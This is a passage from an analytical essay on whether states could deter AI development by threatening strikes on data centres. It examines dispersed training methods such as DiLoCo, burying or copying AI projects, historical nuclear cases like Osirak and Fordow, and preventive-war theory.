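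The original DiLoCo method sends the whole model at once, so it needs a fast link briefly and leaves it idle the rest of the time. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. The sites still have to keep pace with one another, so one that stops can delay the others.

Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed that requirement. In their method, a central program collects each fragment from whichever groups of chips have sent it, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. The program can proceed with a fragment from only one group, but it waits briefly for others when there is time to spare. A group that has been disconnected for a long time gets a recent copy of the model from another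 group and rejoins.

In a simulation of a 5-billion-weight model training across eight data centres, ordinary training needed links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time. The new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, with the corrections to the model's weights rounded to four bits each.

Google's engineers divided training among independent groups of chips to cope with broken chips, but this would also help a project under attack. In one simulation, they assumed 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one broke roughly every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could drop the failed parts and continue did useful work 58 per cent of the time, while training with eight independent groups did so 88 per cent of the time. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88 per cent with 27 per cent, because its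 baseline cannot drop failed parts. A bombed data centre would be out of action for much longer than a broken chip, but Google also tested the loss of entire groups, and training continued.

### What the savings cost

Exchanging corrections between machines less often can make the finished model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports tests on a small language model, scored by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. With two machines, perplexity was 34.1 when they exchanged corrections at every step, 35.4 when they did so every 128 steps and 36.4 every 512. With four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better score than exchanging at every step, so some of these differences are probably noise.

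Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates from published tests that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a run at one site. The sixfold figure is very uncertain because nobody has tested a run split among anywhere near that many sites.

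Google's more recent results suggest a smaller loss. Douillard and colleagues found that training with eight groups matched ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. The new method did slightly worse when the smallest model had little training data, and slightly better when it had 50 times as much. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also cites evidence that these methods improve as models grow. These findings make dispersing a large project look more feasible, but the largest model in Google's quality comparison had less than a hundredth of the trillion weights in the earlier example.

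### The largest runs so far

Companies already train single models in more than one data centre, though they disclose few details. Google split its Gemini 2.5 training run across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. Google also trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* could not establish how many or how far apart they were. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple sites too. In May 2025 the chip designer Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

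Google's own long-distance test used a smaller model, with 12 billion weights. Google placed eight groups of chips in four US regions, with links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and the run was about as fast as one with all the chips in one place. Douillard says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The technical paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would have arranged faster links in advance.

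Other groups have trained models over the internet on computers with many different owners. The table compares three of these models with one that Meta trained in the ordinary way and released in 2023. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Where it trained | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of chips, 112 chips in all | 32.7 |
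| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | Over the internet, with approved participants | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Over the internet, about 70 contributors | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Meta | 70 billion | Conventional data centre | 65.6 |

The scores come from *Covenant-72B* (2026), by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, who built the Covenant model. Covenant scored below Meta's model on most of the other tests, though Meta used nearly twice as much training text. Consilience was still in training when they tested it, and that version did no better than guessing on MMLU. The count of 70 contributors comes from a rival, 0G Labs (2026).

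INTELLECT-1 used the basic form of DiLoCo. Its machines alternated between computing for about 38 minutes and exchanging results for 7, so they spent 84 per cent of the time computing. Covenant's machines compressed their updates much further. From each block of 4,096 values, a machine sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and an update to the whole model from 288 gigabytes to about 2. The machines kept a record of what they had left out and added most of it to later updates.

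0G Labs disputes Covenant's claim to the record and says it trained a 107-billion-weight model in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit connections. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes the method, but 0G Labs had a commercial reason to promote the result. In March 2026 it announced that it was training the model again in public and would release the weights, which would give outsiders a much better way to judge the result. In June 2026 another company, Pluralis, ran a training job for an 8-billion-weight model on thousands of chips of different types, some in gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026).

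All these training runs over the internet were small compared with those of the leading companies. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest had taken about a thousandth of the computation used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4.

### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

A company with enough money can also solve the problem by buying faster links. In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out how to train one model with 10 gigawatts of computers spread over 23 sites. The data centres would stand beside existing gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of new fibre-optic cable would connect them. Together they would hold about 3.7 million chips and train a model with 72 trillion weights in around 100 days.

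The run has 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. The sites exchange corrections at every step, so the model loses none of its quality. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, which would make the run at most five days longer than in a single data centre. A signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. The amount of data is a bigger problem, because neighbouring sites need links of 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

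The estimate assumes current hardware and a run that consists entirely of the kind of training that needs the most communication between sites. But developers now use much of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its scores. Sites can generate these attempts with much less communication. Prime Intellect generated them on more than 800 machines connected over the internet when it trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. An intelligence recursion, MAIM's red line, might be easy to disperse for the same reason if it consisted mainly of AI systems working on separate experiments.

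The main reason to build such a network is access to electricity. American utilities take more than 55 months to process a request for 200 megawatts or more, and they are reluctant to commit several gigawatts to one customer. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power, then link several once a project passes 10 gigawatts. Microsoft already plans to connect its large AI data centres. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, says the company has signed more than $10 billion of fibre deals, Transformer reports. A company could therefore disperse its computers before any government draws a red line, as North Korea had most of its artillery before the dispute over Yongbyon.

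However, a network spread out to get enough electricity may still be vulnerable to attack. If all 23 sites exchange corrections at every step, losing one of them, or the cable to it, stops the others until engineers rearrange the run. An attacker that only wanted to interrupt training could target any of the sites or the thousands of kilometres of cable. Decoupled training removes most of this weakness but may reduce the model's quality.

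### Training over the internet

Home internet connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second. If computers on such connections exchanged corrections at every step, they would need about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion weights. Epoch AI thinks combining the newer methods could make even very large runs technically possible. It is more doubtful that the organisers could gather enough computers.

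The largest active network found in December 2025 for training AI over the internet had about a three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading data centre. The biggest training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the leading companies' runs had been growing 5-fold. If both rates continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

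Epoch AI uses two comparisons to estimate how large internet training networks could become. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. The machines and sites behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. From these, it concludes that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to reach the leading companies' scale this decade.

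A government could order the owners of AI chips to take part instead of relying on volunteers. The world's AI chips were then equal to about 15.7 million of Nvidia's H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2 per cent of that total. A state with a large share of the rest could probably assemble a bigger network than Epoch AI expects from private groups. But most of those chips are in commercial data centres, and a rival may already know where the larger centres are.

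### What an attacker would have to destroy

An AI project can disperse its large campuses, its smaller groups of chips or just its finished model. The times in this table are rough judgements.

| What the project spreads | Time needed | How visible it is | What survives a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training across a few large linked campuses | A year or more for each new campus | Visible from space | Any campus the attacker misses |
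| Training across many small sites | Months, if the chips already exist | Hard to tell from ordinary computing | Every site the attacker has not found |
| Copies of the finished weights | Minutes to hours | Almost invisible | The whole model, if one copy survives |

Spreading a project over several large campuses protects it mainly by raising the cost of an attack. Suppose a project has eight campuses at known locations, and a rival wants to destroy at least six so that the run slows to a quarter of its speed or less. If each strike has a 0.9 chance of working, the rival will succeed about 96 per cent of the time, which is better than its chance against a single campus, but it has to make eight strikes. If the first costs 40, as in the earlier examples, and each of the others adds 10, the total is 110. That is more than the 100 the rival would gain from stopping the project, so it would not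 attack.

The target could also replace some of what it lost. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips in one run without losing quality, even though some groups of chips were much slower than others. They also added spare groups partway through a run, and doubling the number of groups for half of the work cut training time by 25 per cent. After an attack, a project could bring in older chips from elsewhere, much as cloud companies move their customers' work when a data centre fails.

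With many small sites, the attacker's main problem is finding the right ones. Suppose a country has 200 small data centres, ten of which belong to the project. A rival's analysts identify nine of the ten but also wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the others. Their target list then has 28 sites, 19 of which have nothing to do with the project. Bombing all 28 would do great harm to bystanders and still leave one of the project's sites running. The small sites therefore lower p, as Iraq's hidden plants did, and the wrongly suspected sites raise C.

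Copying the weights protects a finished model even better. A state that splits its enriched uranium among ten sites has a tenth of it at each, but a state that copies a model to ten sites has the complete model at each. The 160 seconds in the first example are far too long to wait at every training step, but they hardly matter when the model is copied only once. After that, bombing the data centre that trained the model would not remove it, and V would be only the value of preventing further work.

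A rival that wants to stop a particular model from existing therefore has to act before training ends, as Israel did when it bombed Osirak before Iraq could start the reactor. Dispersed training makes that harder, because every site using DiLoCo or one of its successors already has a nearly current copy of the whole model. If an attacker destroyed seven of eight sites, the eighth could still have almost all the training progress, though the project would have far less computing power to continue.

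The copies still need computers to run on. A dozen or so of the best chips have enough memory for a model of this size, so a state could run one copy in a very small building. But an intelligence recursion would probably need thousands of copies working at once, and a strike on the large data centres could still prevent that.

Extra sites also give spies more places to try. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year, a project with 20 sites would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one a year.

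Sabotage is a particular danger when the project does not control every site, because an infiltrator could send false updates that damage the shared model. Covenant's organisers let anyone with suitable computers take part, so they needed a defence. According to Lidin and colleagues, a program tested whether selected updates improved the model and compared their effect on each participant's assigned data with their effect on other data. The organisers also scaled the updates so that no single one could dominate the average. A state using only its own data centres would face less risk of sabotage, but it would still have to trust the staff at every site.

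### Needing fewer chips each year

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing. The rate is very uncertain, but if the computing needed fell sixfold each year, a training run that needed 100,000 chips would need about 17,000 after one year and 2,800 after two. If it fell threefold each year, the figures would be about 33,000 and 11,000.

In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, each chip accounts for about 2.7 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 100,000 chips need 270 megawatts, but 17,000 need only about 46. The 17,000 chips would fit in a 50-megawatt bunker, or in ten sites of less than 5 megawatts each. A target that could not bury or disperse a project of 100,000 chips might therefore be able to do so a year later, if the project then needed only 17,000.

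A rival's ability to find the project could become outdated just as quickly. If the rival can reliably detect any AI data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts, the 270-megawatt run would drop below that limit in about seven months with a sixfold yearly gain, or about eleven with a threefold gain. A red line that counts chips or electricity would have to become stricter each year to cover the same level of AI capability, and each revision would bring more ordinary data centres under suspicion.

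Improvements that allow smaller training runs help the target less if it has to stay ahead of its rivals, because anyone with larger data centres can use the same improvements to build a better system. Smaller runs help most when the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as the level needed to start an intelligence recursion. A state that has reached that level may no longer need the largest campus.

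### What a rival can see

MAIM works only if states can tell when a rival is getting close to the red line. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that they probably can't tell reliably. He thinks intelligence agencies will watch chips and data centres and miss improvements in algorithms, model design and the use of data. His example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had built it with much less computing power than they expected.

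Like David Abecassis, Arnold fears that progress could come too suddenly for a rival to respond. The work is also already spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, so there is a great deal to watch. This is a different kind of decentralisation from splitting one training run across sites. Arnold adds that closer observation could itself cause a crisis, because spying on a project's progress looks very much like stealing its secrets.

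He describes how a state could see its rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack an AI project that does not exist, or miss a real breakthrough and lose its chance to respond. A frightened government might decide that a mistaken attack was the smaller risk. A rival that expected this would have a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would reduce them. Under these proposals, states would talk regularly about where the lines are and build ways to check on each other, such as verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres.

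They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem. But their reply does not show that deterrence would work before these checks exist, and they describe research on the checks as early, though promising. Arnold similarly complains that *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves the problem of less centralised development to AI-assisted verification in the "far future". A state could disperse its project well before then.

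For now, the largest AI projects are hard to conceal because of their size. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think rivals can probably see much of what is happening while leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Epoch AI's network of 23 sites would still be easy to track, since each data centre would be very large and the cables between them would need permits across several states. Training over the internet would require neither very large data centres nor cables that need permits. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that models trained this way will stay far behind those of the leading companies.

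Finding an undeclared data centre is a separate problem from inspecting a known one. Barnett and Scher's list of about 400 open research questions includes how governments could monitor computers they already know about. Location checks and inspections would help most with these known computers. For undeclared sites, a rival would have to rely on evidence such as satellite images, electricity use and chip sales records. This evidence can show that a building contains many computers or that chips are unaccounted for, but it may not show what the computers are doing. American analysts had the same problem with Iraq's enrichment plants in 1991.

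## What the cases share and where they differ

The first five rows of this table cover weapons programmes that faced a real threat. The last two cover ways of protecting an AI project.

| Case | Countermeasure | Before or after the line | Time until it mattered | Term it moved | What the threatening state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq after 1981 | Secret plants at many sites | After Israel's strike and warning | Most of a decade | p, because attackers could not find the sites | Israel did not strike again; a US-led coalition bombed in 1991 and knew of fewer than half the sites |
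| North Korea | Artillery within range of Seoul | Mostly before | None, since the guns were already there | C | The United States planned a strike, then negotiated |
| Libya, Tarhuna | Tunnels under about 30 metres of rock | Before Perry's warning, after threats against Rabta | Four years of digging before the warning; never finished | p for ordinary bombs, C for a nuclear one | The United States threatened but did not strike |
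| Iran, Fordow | Halls under 80 to 90 metres of rock | After general threats, before the lines of 2012 | About five years | p, much more for Israel than for the United States | Israel left it alone; the United States bombed it in 2025 |
| Iran, Pickaxe Mountain | Tunnels under granite | After | Six years and still unfinished | p, while V stayed low because the halls were probably not in use | The United States threatened but had not struck by early December 2026 |
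| Buried AI data centre | Bunker | No line yet | An estimated four and a half to seven and a half years | p | No threat yet |
| Dispersed AI project | Several sites, or copies of the weights | No line yet | Minutes for copies, a year or more for a new campus | p and C | No threat yet |

The targets seem to have reacted to attacks and near-attacks more than to carefully worded red lines. Iraq turned to secret plants after Israel bombed its reactor, Libya started digging after Washington threatened to bomb Rabta, and Iran started on Pickaxe Mountain within months of the explosion at Natanz. The more specific red lines, such as Perry's in 1996 and Netanyahu's in 2012, came when the digging was well advanced or finished.

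Both attacks on a protected programme, in 1991 and 2025, came during a war that had already begun, when another raid added little to C. AI data centres could be at risk for the same reason, even if nobody draws a red line around them. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, writes that in a war over Taiwan the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken or coerce its rival.

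### Why a closing window can cause a war

If a target will soon be immune, the threatening state has a reason to strike while it still can. The rule p × V > C explains when a state would rather strike than do nothing, but Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that this kind of reasoning is incomplete. Because both sides lose something by fighting, there should be a deal that both would prefer, and Fearon uses a simple bargaining model to show that one exists under very broad conditions. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides could not reach such a deal.

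Fearon assumes each state behaves like a single rational person who bears the costs of war. He sets aside leaders who send others to fight and lose nothing themselves, although he thinks they matter a great deal in practice. He also thinks states can nearly always find a way to divide what they are disputing.

On these assumptions, Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, which it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Iran's refusal to let inspectors into Pickaxe Mountain creates this kind of uncertainty. The other is a commitment problem, in which a good deal is available but one side would later gain by breaking it. Fearon traces preventive war to this second problem. A rival's growing power isn't enough to explain it, because the rival could offer concessions while still weak.

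In the earlier example of a site moving underground, striking the open site is worth 50 to the threatening state, an expected gain of 90 less a cost of 40. Both states would prefer that the target never cross the line, because the threatening state would then get the full 100 without the cost of a strike, and the target would avoid a loss of 100. But once the tunnel is finished, a strike has an expected gain of 40 and a cost of 60, so the target can break its promise not to cross the line, gain 50 and expect no attack. The threatening state can foresee this, so it disregards the promise and strikes before the tunnel is finished.

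The target could still prevent the strike by immediately giving up something that it cannot quickly take back and that is worth at least 50 to the other side. Iran made this kind of concession after the 2015 deal, when it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia.

Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism operates in preventive wars, in attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power. He gives the example of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. The land it surrendered to Germany contained its main border fortifications, and it could not resist when Germany took over the rest of the Czech lands the following March. Similarly, whoever gets their way over a half-built tunnel will be stronger in the next dispute.

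Powell's argument applies to shifts in power that are both large and fast. A target can offset a slow shift with a series of small concessions. If the value of the chance to strike falls evenly from 50 to zero over 18 months, the threatening state loses about 2.8 for each month it waits, and the target only has to offer that much each month. If the whole 50 disappears on the day a reactor starts up, the target has to offer all of it at once.

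Fearon and Powell take the shift in power as given. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the target chooses whether to invest in that shift, which fits a tunnel better. They find that the threat of war reliably deters only investments that the rival can see, and that the more effective preventive strikes are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. This may be because the threat of effective strikes deters most states that would otherwise arm, so more of the suspicious signs come from states that are not arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons programme.

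These theories mostly predict that the threatening state will be the one to attack. In Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state does not start a war, because peace lets it grow stronger. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak and rising states that did go to war. A target that is still burying its facilities has good reason to avoid a fight, but it might start one anyway.

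### What happened when windows closed

Osirak fits the theory best. Once the reactor started, bombing it would have been too dangerous for people in Baghdad, so Israel had a fixed deadline and attacked before it. Iraq also could not have made a believable promise about how it would use a working reactor.

Israel did not strike Fordow while it still had the chance. The United States could probably still strike later, so Israel lost less by waiting than it would have alone. For a time, Iran also kept its stock of 20 per cent enriched uranium below Netanyahu's limit, which served as a small concession that inspectors could check. Conditions for a strike had been improving by the time the United States attacked in 2025. The American bomb was better, Hezbollah was weak, and Israel had just destroyed many of Iran's air defences.

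In 1994, North Korea's plan to unload its reactor also gave Washington a deadline. But Seoul was already within range of the North's artillery, so striking quickly would not have avoided the retaliation that worried Perry, and the deadline led instead to a negotiated freeze.

American intelligence knew about Tarhuna, Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain while they were under construction, but nobody bombed the tunnels during that time. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of war deters a visible investment only if that investment would shift power enough to make a war worthwhile, and an empty tunnel hardly shifts power at all. Attackers also hope that better weapons will let them strike protected sites later, as the GBU-57 did for the United States. At Osirak, by contrast, the valuable reactor itself was about to gain protection.

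None of the five cases therefore shows a target provoking an attack by hardening. This is only weak reassurance, because none of them involved a working project about to gain nearly complete protection all at once. An AI developer could create that situation by preparing a bunker and then moving an advanced model into it. Copying the weights is so quick that a rival would have no time to respond once the move began. The dangerous period would be the weeks before the bunker opened, if the rival knew the date and thought the bunker would hold everything the project needed.

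### Targets that gave way early

Long disputes leave evidence such as tunnels, inspection reports and satellite photographs, but a government that drops its plans after the first warning may leave almost nothing to study. A history built from well-known cases will therefore overstate how often threatened states resist.

Suppose 20 states face a threat. Twelve give way within a year, three are bombed before they can protect anything, and five build bunkers and are still in dispute a decade later. Someone who looks only at the long disputes will conclude that every threatened state hardens its programme, when only a quarter did. They will also greatly overestimate how often red lines fail.

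Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), cited in Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that the states most vulnerable to American sanctions tend not to start nuclear weapons programmes. Those that do start are the least vulnerable, so sanctions look feeble when Washington imposes them. Red lines could easily look feeble for the same reason. Among these cases, Libya's unfinished tunnels at Tarhuna come closest to an early retreat, and they are well known mainly because American officials talked about them so much.

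The cases are also somewhat biased in the other direction, because they leave out any programme that a target hid so well that it never came to light. Inspectors might have missed much of Iraq's programme if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait.

Neither bias affects engineering facts, such as how long a tunnel takes to dig. But these cases are a poor basis for estimating how often a red line causes a target to harden its sites.

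### RAND's estimate for AI

Burdette and Demelash apply the theory of preventive war to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes RAND's version of their study at length in his newsletter. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, it lists four things that determine the pressure to attack:

- how large, fast and lasting the expected shift in power is;
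- how well the available means of attack would work;
- what they would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including pressure from it to make large concessions once it is stronger.

The first affects V, the second is p, and the third is C. The fourth also affects V, because a stronger rival is dangerous only if it would use its strength. Suppose V is 100 when a later conflict is certain. If leaders think there is only an even chance of conflict, V falls to 50, and an attack on the open site in the earlier example has an expected gain of 45 against a cost of 40. A small change in any of the estimates would then be enough to prevent the attack.

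The RAND version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* puts the probability of war low in absolute terms, but judges that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI may have better weapons and will know from experience what the technology can do. MAIM is mainly about the opposite danger, in which a state that is behind sabotages the leader. If RAND is right, the project in second place may need protection more than the leading one.

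The risk of an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. In a passage Clark quotes, RAND finds that an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If they expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, they will think they have time to catch up. Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, since convincing leaders that AI is extremely powerful could make them more willing to attack.

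Mueller similarly warns against overselling AGI's military potential, but he admits that the US government has little control over such claims. AI companies have a strong incentive to promise dramatic results to attract investment. He also suggests that China's leaders might not want to attack. They could let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, and they might doubt that Washington could control what a private laboratory had built.

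According to the abstract of RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially powerful, but it could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that includes Mueller's chapter, thinks that a long period of uncertainty is the main danger and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the problem, because competitors who hurry will cut corners on safety and security. A faster race would also give a threatened state less time to find out whether its fears were justified.

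RAND recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres to make an attack less attractive. Finished protection should have that effect, but a rival that already believes AGI will be decisive has a reason to attack sooner if it sees the protection being built. The work is therefore safest if it starts early, while few leaders think the stakes are high enough for a war.

### Forbidding the countermeasure

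A threatening state could draw its red line at tunnelling instead of waiting for a nuclear plant or an AI model. Satellites can often spot a tunnel years before it is ready, and an attack at that stage does not require bunker-busting bombs.

However, the threat is hard to believe. Stopping a tunnel keeps a later strike possible, which is worth 50 in the earlier example, but only if the target would go on to install something worth striking. If attacking the tunnel costs 40 and is certain to work, the threatening state will attack only if it thinks the chance of such an installation is above 80 per cent. In a war, when another raid might cost only 15, it would need to put that chance above 30 per cent.

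The target can also give an innocent reason for the work, as Libya did with its water project. Innocent reasons are even easier to find in AI, because companies need several sites to get enough electricity and good computer security to keep out criminals. A government that forbade either would be threatening force over things it wanted its own companies to do.

Mueller adds that when a line is precise, the opponent knows how close it can safely come. A line against tunnels more than 20 metres deep, for example, would encourage the opponent to dig to 19 metres.

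### Agreeing to stay vulnerable

Two states could agree that neither will protect its AI projects against the other. Supporters point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. The treaty allowed each side two defended areas with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. Because neither side could block the other's retaliation, neither could expect to win by striking first, and neither had to build more missiles to get through the other's defences. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

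Mueller doubts the comparison holds. He thinks the superpowers remained vulnerable mainly because physics makes missile defence difficult, and much less because they wanted to be. The treaty required them to give up defences that would not have worked very well anyway. A pact on AI would require states to give up protection that does work, such as spare transformers and better security. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and it is already so large and duplicated that making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult.

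Inspection is another obstacle. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look alike and are so widespread in the economy that inspectors able to tell them apart would also learn valuable secrets. A ban on bunkers and missile defences around data centres would avoid some of this, because outsiders can see both without reading a model's code. Long construction times made the 1972 treaty easier to police. American satellites found a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it was working, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and dismantled the radar.

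A narrow pact of this kind could therefore work for concrete and missiles, but it would not stop a state from copying the weights in minutes without anyone noticing. The parties would also need a reason to sign. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that risks such as misuse or misaligned AI could create the conditions for cooperation if they build up over time.

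### Building better means of attack

The United States responded to buried sites by developing a heavier bomb and studying Fordow for more than 15 years. This kept the US threat credible after Israel's no longer was. A state could do the same with AI projects, for example by developing better ways to get into protected networks. Improving the means of attack is the only one of these remedies that needs no agreement and no change in the threat.

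It is also slow and very expensive, and the target learns from each use, as Iran presumably did from the strike on Fordow's shafts. Weapons that can reach a rival's best-protected sites also frighten the rival, which may then dig deeper or consider striking first. Debs and Monteiro's result also suggests that better means of attack could lead to more attacks on innocent projects. That risk seems particularly serious with AI, because it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is doing.

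### Giving up the threat

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that states should not make threats like MAIM's at all. It argues that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably never be reliable enough to justify a war. A state could also escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before its rival struck, since it could then block the attack.

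Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative in RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The name recalls Cold War plans to ride out a nuclear attack and still be able to respond. The strategy calls for making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

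Resilience has its own weaknesses as a deterrent. The owner pays for it in advance, even if no attack comes, and the attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller also points out that a low chance of success will not deter an attack that costs very little. With V at 100 and C at 1, a cyberattack is worth trying whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. Protection against hackers therefore works better if the victim can also identify and punish them. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks one of the few measures with no obvious drawback.

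A rival might see a resilience programme as the kind of hardening that ends its chance to enforce a red line. Mueller thinks this danger is fairly small, because spare power equipment and backup sites give a state little new ability to attack anyone.

The more serious objection is that no amount of resilience would help a state against a rival whose AI could disarm it. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI probably could not disarm a state with well-prepared nuclear forces, because nobody could properly test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep critical systems off networks. He adds that if AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could move to lakes such as Superior and Baikal, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not follow. On this view, losing the race would be damaging but survivable,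 so V would be far lower than the value assumed in MAIM and there would be much less reason to threaten an attack. A government that did not trust its own deterrent to survive would be unlikely to accept this argument, even if Fearon were right.
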